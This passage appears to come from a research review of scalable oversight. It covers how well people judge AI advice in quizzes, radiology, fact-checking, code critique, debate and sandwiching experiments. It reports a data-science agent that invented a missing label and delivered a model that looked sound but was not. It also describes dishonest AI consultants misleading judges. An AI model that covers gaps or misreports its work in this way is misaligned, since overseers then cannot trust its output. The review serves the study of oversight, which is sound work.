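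The contest made this easier because its question writers tried to find questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, so the players often knew something the agents did not. A quiz question also contains clues that players can use to test an answer. Someone who can't recall a composer's name may recognise it on seeing it, then notice that it fits the dates and the opera in the question. When the players didn't know an answer but at least one agent did, they worked out which answer to trust 83.3% of the time. Many diagnoses have no clues that a non-specialist could check in this way.

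The teams could also compare two agents, and they cited the agents' agreement as the reason for more than half of their changes of answer. But agreement could mislead them. When one agent made the same mistake as a team and the other agent was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

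Quiz teams of middling skill best balanced accepting good AI advice with rejecting bad advice. One strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. In another part of the game, AI agents could answer for a team unless the team muted them. Muting gained points for eight of the nine teams. The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily.

### Difficulty, confidence and knowing the AI's record

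People may follow wrong advice because the question is hard, not because the advice is persuasive. In the tutoring experiment, the AI's mistakes were on items that people also found difficult. Without AI, both groups got more than half of those items wrong, compared with about a quarter of the rest. Seeing the AI's verdict accounted for only 22 points of the non-tutors' 75.5% error rate with wrong advice, so that rate overstates how much they deferred to the AI. Results from studies with no unaided condition, like those of Dratsch and Gaube, can't be corrected this way.

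Advice is also harder to reject when the case is difficult. Among Gaube and colleagues' eight X-rays, wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors are known to miss things. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The readers of the aneurysm scans had the same images and did about equally well without AI, yet only the less experienced ones changed their ratings when the AI raised a false alarm.

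Confidence explains more of the difference. Tschandl and colleagues used the time people took to answer as a rough measure of confidence. When the AI's advice contradicted experts' diagnoses, they changed them 29.8% of the time if they had been confident and 53.9% if they had not. This helped them, because confident experts were usually right. They gained 13.4% from advice when unsure and nothing when sure. The least experienced participants tended to accept contrary advice even when they were confident. That might be sensible if they knew their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, but it left them without a way to tell when to reject the advice.

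Feeling like an expert is enough to make people resist advice. The tutors were no better than the public at judging praise, but they rejected more of the AI's verdicts. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so visible mistakes by the AI can't explain the decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of reconciling each recommendation with one's own opinion.

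Knowing more about the AI's reliability might solve both problems, by encouraging novices to doubt a poor assistant and experts to trust a good one, but there is little evidence for this. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing people's ages, telling people how accurate the AI was didn't change how they misused its advice. The radiologists studied by Yu, Moehring and colleagues had training on the AI and saw examples of its predictions before they started, but bad predictions still misled them. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists' early experience with the system was misleading, because it was right on all of the first ten mammograms.

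The trivia players are the best counterexample. When their two agents disagreed and one was right, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They also learned to draft the more accurate agents. But they referred to an agent's reputation in only about 2% of cases when changing an answer, so they may have got better at judging the answers themselves, or at reading the agents' explanations. The referee also told them after each question whether their final answer was right, which is feedback most overseers lack.

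### Checking a longer piece of work

In most of these experiments, participants give one answer at a time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company spend half an hour on a data-science project with an AI agent. Eight were experts in data science and 12 were novices, based on their self-reported skills. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions.

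Working alone, the agent covered up this gap by inventing a label for which employees had left, based on figures such as their activity at work. It then trained a model to predict that label from the same figures. The model scored above 90% only because it was recovering a rule the agent had made up, but nothing in the finished document looked wrong.

Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw and didn't notice it. They were four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. The only two who noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw were experienced data scientists. Expertise seems to have been necessary for catching the error, but most of the experts missed it.

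Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts differed mainly in how they worked. One who scored zero had handed the work to several agents and run out of time to review it, explaining, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." Across all 20 participants, those who made more of the decisions themselves understood their work better but finished less of it. Half the novices produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts.

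Ma and colleagues present these as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Every participant got flawed default output from the agent, so the experiment can't show whether the careful experts would also have wasted time doubting good work. In a follow-up exercise, participants reviewed someone else's analysis without AI. Seventy percent noticed that it had wrongly left out people who didn't use the product. Nobody noticed that it reported correlations of almost exactly zero and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean, though they could have caught this just by comparing the text with the numbers.

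## Do explanations help people who cannot check the answer themselves?

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to judge the reasons for it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Few people could say offhand whether this is true. ChatGPT explained that Voyager 2 flew past in 1989, that no other spacecraft has been there, and that Neptune has 14 known moons. The reader can then look up two facts and make one comparison, each of which is easier than answering the original question.

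Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue against the claim. It wrote that more than one spacecraft must have visited Neptune because people have proposed further missions, and that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. A reader can reject both arguments without knowing any astronomy. But if ChatGPT had written that Neptune has 12 moons, the reader would have had to look up the number or take it on trust, and a fluent paragraph full of names and dates is easier to trust. An explanation can therefore lower the competence a person needs, or it can make an answer more persuasive without making it any easier to judge.

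### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

In many early studies, people did better with an AI that explained itself, but they would have done better still by copying it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations do more than encourage copying, using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone with assistance saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

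On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, though, highlighting raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

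Well-written explanations didn't solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers took arguments for the right options from a test-preparation book, condensed them, and made up equally polished arguments for the wrong options. Only 2% of participants reported using these arguments to check the AI, compared with 17% on the reviews.

Si and colleagues tested people on a task they were worse at. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that others had written to fool fact-checkers. Their accuracy was 59% with only the claims, 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT that included a verdict, and 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia. They spent about a minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half minutes with the passages. The table divides the results by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

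| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations met the minimum for gain but not the minimum for added value. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

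People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts" and was "submerged in soil" in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in the Bronx. Even a reader who has never heard of Hughes can see that this explanation supports the claim. But some false explanations don't contradict themselves. ChatGPT wrote that a baseball manager ranks third in career wins when he ranks fifth, and some readers believed it.

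These results come from older systems. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably contradict itself less often, which would make its remaining errors harder for a novice to catch. Recent work shows a similar pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised people's acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

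### When checking costs less than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general reason for these disappointing results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the task from scratch. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that influenced it most. Fok and Weld think this can help engineers debug a system but rarely helps anyone judge a single case.

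Mazes are a favorable case for the thesis. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws its path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Anyone who knows the rules of mazes can do this, including people who would never have found the path. Fok and Weld suggest that even drawing 90% of the path might save enough effort to be worthwhile.

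A line drawn through a maze without crossing a wall proves that there is a way through. If the line crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another route. The explanation can also stop helping if the question changes. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but the reader would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

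An AI might explain a diagnosis of lung cancer by highlighting the part of the scan that influenced it. If the highlighted area is outside the lung, a person who knows where the lungs are has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If it is inside the lung, they still have to decide whether the spot is a tumour, which is most of the original problem, because the AI may have highlighted the right area and misjudged it. The AI may also be right about the cancer for a bad reason, and then a reader who rejects the diagnosis because of the explanation will be wrong. Knowing some anatomy is therefore enough to catch a few gross errors, but confirming the diagnosis still takes a radiologist's skill.

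The brain-scan experiment described earlier fits this account. An AI marked suspected aneurysms, so readers knew exactly where to look, but its false alarms still misled inexperienced readers, though they did not mislead very experienced ones. No readers got the AI's verdict without the marks, so the experiment can't show whether the marks helped.

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. One of the five successes is a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues, including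 Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among the failures.

Maze experiments provide more direct evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people. Over-reliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money people could earn. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the task or the risk of trusting the AI. People may therefore accept a wrong answer that they could have checked.

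### Evidence with and without the AI's conclusions

If Fok and Weld are right, fact-checkers should benefit more from quotations they can compare with a claim than from an AI's opinion of the claim. Jain and colleagues tested a prediction close to this one. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes their project as a kind of sandwiching, with expert fact-checkers as the stronger group.

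The task was to judge whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. An example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The AI assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned to a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

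The main comparison used ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All the groups could do their own research online. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

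| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is derived from the other figures in that row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts benefited most from it when it was right, but lost most of that benefit when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence as well didn't prevent this, even though it was fairly accurate and raters could see that it was low. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. With a verdict alone, the drop was not quite significant.

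Quotations selected by the AI were the only form of help that improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Raw search results did not improve accuracy when the AI was right, so the AI's selection seems to have been what helped. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been informative even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

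Whether hiding the verdict helps depends on how accurate the AI is. If raters had reacted the same way to a better or worse AI, they would have been more accurate with quotations alone than with reasoning and verdicts as long as the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Between about 74% and 76%, reasoning and verdicts would have worked best, and above that, copying the AI's verdict would have been more accurate than either.

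The advantage of quotations is also less certain than the table suggests. Overall, they improved accuracy significantly compared with no help, but not compared with the version that included reasoning and verdicts. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus of an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% right. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.4% with quotations, but the difference could be due to chance. Unlike the payments in the maze experiments, the bonus didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts. In a later round, with more practised raters, quotations made no significant difference.

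### Giving people only the cases where they can help

In the arrangement described earlier, which Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridization, people decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided every sentence above the 62% cut-off. Even with unaided raters deciding by majority vote, this arrangement was right on 89.3% of all sentences, which is better than the AI alone. With raters who saw the quotations, it was right on 91.3%.

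Practice may explain part of that last rise, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The round that produced the 91.3% was open to people who had taken part before. In the later round, where the raters were also practised, the arrangement reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

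The arrangement works because the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well, and because the sentences that are hard for the AI are not always quite as hard for people. It lowers the minimum competence people need to add value, since they only have to be more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence is lowest. But they never see the errors the AI makes with high confidence. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences and decided about 125 of those alone, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

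### What a reader has to know already

Jain and colleagues' raters could look things up, and many of Bansal's could have judged the reviews without help. To study people who can't check an answer, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

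There were five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer), or a summary of that trace. The table shows how often people in each group judged the answer correctly.

| Participant's own rating | Answer only | Argument for | For and against | Reasoning trace | Summary of trace |
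|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 51.8% |
| Can't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

On problems they couldn't solve, people given only the answer did about as well as guessing, and those given a trace, a summary or both sides did about ten points better. If this difference is real, people can benefit from an explanation even when they can't solve the problem themselves. People who knew the solution seem to have gained nothing, but Palod and colleagues chose participants who were unlikely to know it, so that result probably rests on few answers.

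In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, a gap of about 6 points. The gap was 21 points for people who also saw traces (75% and 54%) or two-sided arguments, which argue for and against the answer (67.7% and 46.9%). It was 16 points for one-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments only persuaded them. But the gap was as large with traces as with two-sided arguments. Traces seem to have made people more willing to accept right answers, while two-sided arguments seem to have made them warier of wrong ones. With only about 200 judgments per group, even the rise from 6 to 21 points could be chance.

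People's sense that they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether they can check it. When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

Older research describes more precisely what a reader needs. Fok and Weld compare AI advice to group problem solving, which the psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied in the 1980s. On mathematical problems, a group often needed only one member with the right answer, because that person could demonstrate it to the others. Laughlin's conditions for this include a shared language or system of rules, and enough information to reach the solution. The members who can't solve the problem must also know enough to recognise a right solution when they are shown one.

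In the maze, that means knowing what counts as a valid path. In fact-checking, it means understanding the claim, seeing whether a quotation supports it, and knowing which sources to believe. With a medical scan, it means knowing what a tumour looks like. In each case the reader needs a standard for judging the explanation that comes from outside it. They also need some idea of what a complete explanation would include, since a true quotation can mislead if the AI has left out one that contradicts it.

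Even readers with good evidence may lack a standard for judging an AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Participants could always consult two documents about each claim. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

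None of these studies directly measures what a reader needs to know to benefit from an explanation. Bansal and colleagues say that they did not explore expertise, and Si and colleagues leave knowledge of the topic to future work. Warren and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with the claims and found no effect, but someone can be familiar with a claim without knowing how to test it. Palod and colleagues come closest, but they asked people whether they could solve a problem, not whether they could follow and test a solution. They also recruited only people who had studied science at school, because they assumed that anyone else would find every explanation equally opaque. To find the minimum knowledge needed, an experimenter would have to include people without that schooling and test beforehand whether each participant knows the rules and facts that an explanation relies on.

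## Do critiques and debates help people judge work beyond their own ability?

An explanation usually supports the answer it comes with, while critiques and debates raise objections. In experiments, objections have helped people who could follow the work but had missed something, and people who hadn't read a document that the debaters had. The results are much weaker for people who lacked the knowledge needed to answer the question.

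### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. In a typical case, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game. A reader who is told about the omission can confirm it by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

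Some of the people also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, and they found about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were just accepting whatever the model wrote, the researchers had the writers of some summaries plant a flaw that was hard to notice. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers also judged whether the other reported flaws were real. With critiques, people reported 0.96 real flaws per summary instead of 0.62, and the share of reported flaws that were real hardly changed (71% instead of 73%). They therefore reported more flaws that weren't real too, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23.

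These people were capable enough for the task. They could read the whole text, at most about 3,000 words, but were told to read only as much as they needed. The model had learned from critiques written by the same pool of workers, and Saunders and colleagues say it made those workers more careful.

People found fewer flaws in summaries written by larger models, but larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, and this second trend was faster. However, the models seemed to recognise some flawed summaries without being able to say what was wrong, so their critiques would not help even a very competent evaluator find those flaws. This gap between recognising and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models.

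*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, and CriticGPT caught far more of them than other contractors did when reviewing the programs alone. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' results mostly to how little they wrote, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

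CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A longer list is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critic's lists, but they don't know which length would help reviewers most.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list of comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints, so the reviewers must have deleted false complaints more readily than true ones. Reviewers working alone invented even fewer problems but missed many more real ones. The reviewers were experienced programmers, though, and the experiment had no beginners for comparison.

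In another test, CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have believed problems it invented.

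The contractors who graded the critiques could also read a description of the hidden bug, and an overseer would have no such description. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors may struggle to check a critic's more obscure complaints without one.

### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Most experiments on debate with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The earliest, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit. Writers read a story and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, using short extracts as support, and earned a bonus each time a judge picked their side. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help they received.

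Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not help. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers likewise benefited from selected quotations more reliably than from an AI's reasoning. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because each writer had worked alone, so neither side answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

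Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed more time for debate and showed the judge less of the story. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could either question the debaters and continue, for a small point penalty, or stop and decide. The debaters and judges came from the same group of people, mostly members of New York University's debate team.

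Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get an important piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to quote.

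Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer, and judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between AIs helped human judges. They had a newer version of GPT-4 write 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Judges were right 88% of the time with debates, 78% with consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

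However, a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. In the same study, an AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so people would probably have done slightly better by accepting such a model's answer. That works only if the model is honest, and debate is meant for cases where it might not be.

These judges may also have been more capable than most people. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and who explained them well. Michael and colleagues relied largely on competitive debaters. Only Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, which found no benefit, is known to have used ordinary online workers, and those workers had very little time and couldn't ask questions. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the difference in results is due to the judges. The people Khan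 and colleagues excluded might have revealed more about the minimum competence needed than those they kept.

Even among Michael and colleagues' judges, results varied. The best two got all 36 of their debates right. If every judge had been right 84% of the time, the chance of 36 correct verdicts in a row would be about 1 in 500, although such a run is less surprising because these two were the best of a group. In 38% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Judges need patience and attention more than knowledge to avoid these mistakes.

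### A missing document and a missing skill

Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking information but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. A judge who hasn't read the story can still interpret the decisive line as well as anyone once a debater quotes it.

A missing skill is harder to supply. Suppose a judge who doesn't know Lojban, an invented language, has to decide whether a Lojban sentence is grammatical. Seeing the whole sentence wouldn't help. The debaters would have to teach the judge a grammar rule, and the judge would have to apply it correctly and trust that no other rule changes the result. This might work if the rule is simple enough, as in Irving and Askell's debate about quantum computing, which came down to a sum. But the experiments with hidden stories don't test whether debaters can teach a judge a skill.

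Those experiments keep judges' skill the same and withhold some facts from them, so they can't measure how much skill a judge needs. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to gaps in reasoning and persuasion. Their results are still encouraging for people who have the skill to check an AI's work but not the time to read everything it has read, such as an experienced programmer overseeing changes to thousands of files.

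### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues came closer to testing people who lack knowledge. Participants chatted with a language model to try to work out the right answers, without a critic or second debater. Some had questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from school subjects to professional qualifications. Others had QuALITY questions, with the story available but only five minutes to answer.

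| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both sets, people with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points, so they met the minimum for added value as well as the minimum for gain. To cross-examine the model, some asked for individual facts before asking for the answer, some restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. Non-experts seemed able to get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it carefully.

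Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias* and a longer version from 2025, suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. The researchers obtained the transcripts from the original experiment and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent no messages. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to have led to correct answers more often.

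A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole result. MMLU questions have four options. If people know some of the answers and guess the rest, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43%. Suppose they answer those themselves and copy the model on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time. Their total is then

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

or 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. The second assumption is probably too generous, since those questions are likely to be harder for the model too. The close match is therefore partly luck, but it shows that people could have reached such a score without ever catching the model in a mistake.

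The message counts are weaker evidence than they look. People probably ask more about questions they find difficult, and they would get more of those wrong even if every message helped. They also sent more than four messages on average before giving a right answer, which is more than someone would need to copy. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement.

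It matters which explanation is right, because the simple strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* on any question, then

$$\text{gain over the model} = k(1-m)$$

With *k* at 43%, the gain is about 18 points for a model that is right 57.2% of the time and about 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The gain disappears if the model learns everything the people know. The strategy never catches an error on a question outside the evaluator's knowledge, where an overseer most needs help.

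On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference, and the simple strategy would have been little use because people couldn't know the stories beforehand. Participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. They could check the model's work this way because they lacked time rather than the ability to read.

Even when the method worked, people were too sure of the results. When Bowman and colleagues combined participants' votes on MMLU questions, weighted by confidence, the verdicts that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, but someone overseeing new work would not.

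### When the assistant knows more about everything

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments designed so that people would know little that the model didn't. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the rules of evidence in court, medicine (mainly surgery) and Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. They had no web access but received written advice on cross-examining the model, based on what Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Half also saw arguments from the model for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

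| Experiment | What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 55% |
| First | Conversation with the model | 69% |
| First | Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second | The model's answer and the web | 74% |
| Second | The same, with research questions from the model | 73% |
| Second | The web only (ten people) | 73% |

In both experiments, the model alone was right 75% of the time. No group beat it, and in the first experiment, people who had only the conversation did significantly worse. Most groups did about as well as the model, so they could have gotten similar results with much less effort by copying its answers.

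In the first experiment, each participant saw exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly. Of the 192 participants, 72 got that question right. Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 18% of the other questions wrong, which the model had answered correctly. They therefore departed from the model's wrong answers at about twice the rate they departed from its right ones, but they needed three times the rate to match a model that is right 75% of the time.

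The 72 successes also overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that deceives competently or whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

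Seeing arguments for both answers seems to have helped when the model was wrong, and weaker AI judges had shown a similar pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. But Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the two groups did not differ significantly in overall improvement. A possible bonus of £6 made no measurable difference either.

People who were better with numbers or at judging syllogisms did slightly better on the main questions, but these links disappeared in fuller analyses. Scores on two other reasoning tests showed no link. Each person answered only four questions, so even a large difference in ability would be hard to detect, and these results are weak evidence against a general skill at judging.

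### Twenty minutes of research

The research questions in the second experiment were meant to break each problem into parts that a non-expert could check. One problem asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, which GPT-4 took to mean "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of both words, which anyone can do with a dictionary.

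The questions did not help overall. Among the first 67 people to finish, those who received them did slightly worse. For the remaining 39, Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and paid $15 for each right answer, and the disadvantage disappeared. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether the changes were the reason.

The questions were partly to blame. Recchia and colleagues showed specialists the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, along with the six research questions for each. On average, the specialists thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every set contained at least one useful question, but the participants may have lacked the knowledge to pick it out. GPT-4 had marked some questions as high priority, and the specialists considered only 55% of those useful.

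The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some participants believed the answer more because they found no evidence against it. One wrote that they found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

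Further evidence should, on average, lower an ideal Bayesian's confidence in false answers. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose, though by less than their confidence in its right ones. So they either misjudged what they found or found misleading material. The second is plausible because there were only 12 wrong answers, and GPT-4 may have erred on the problems where ordinary sources also mislead people.

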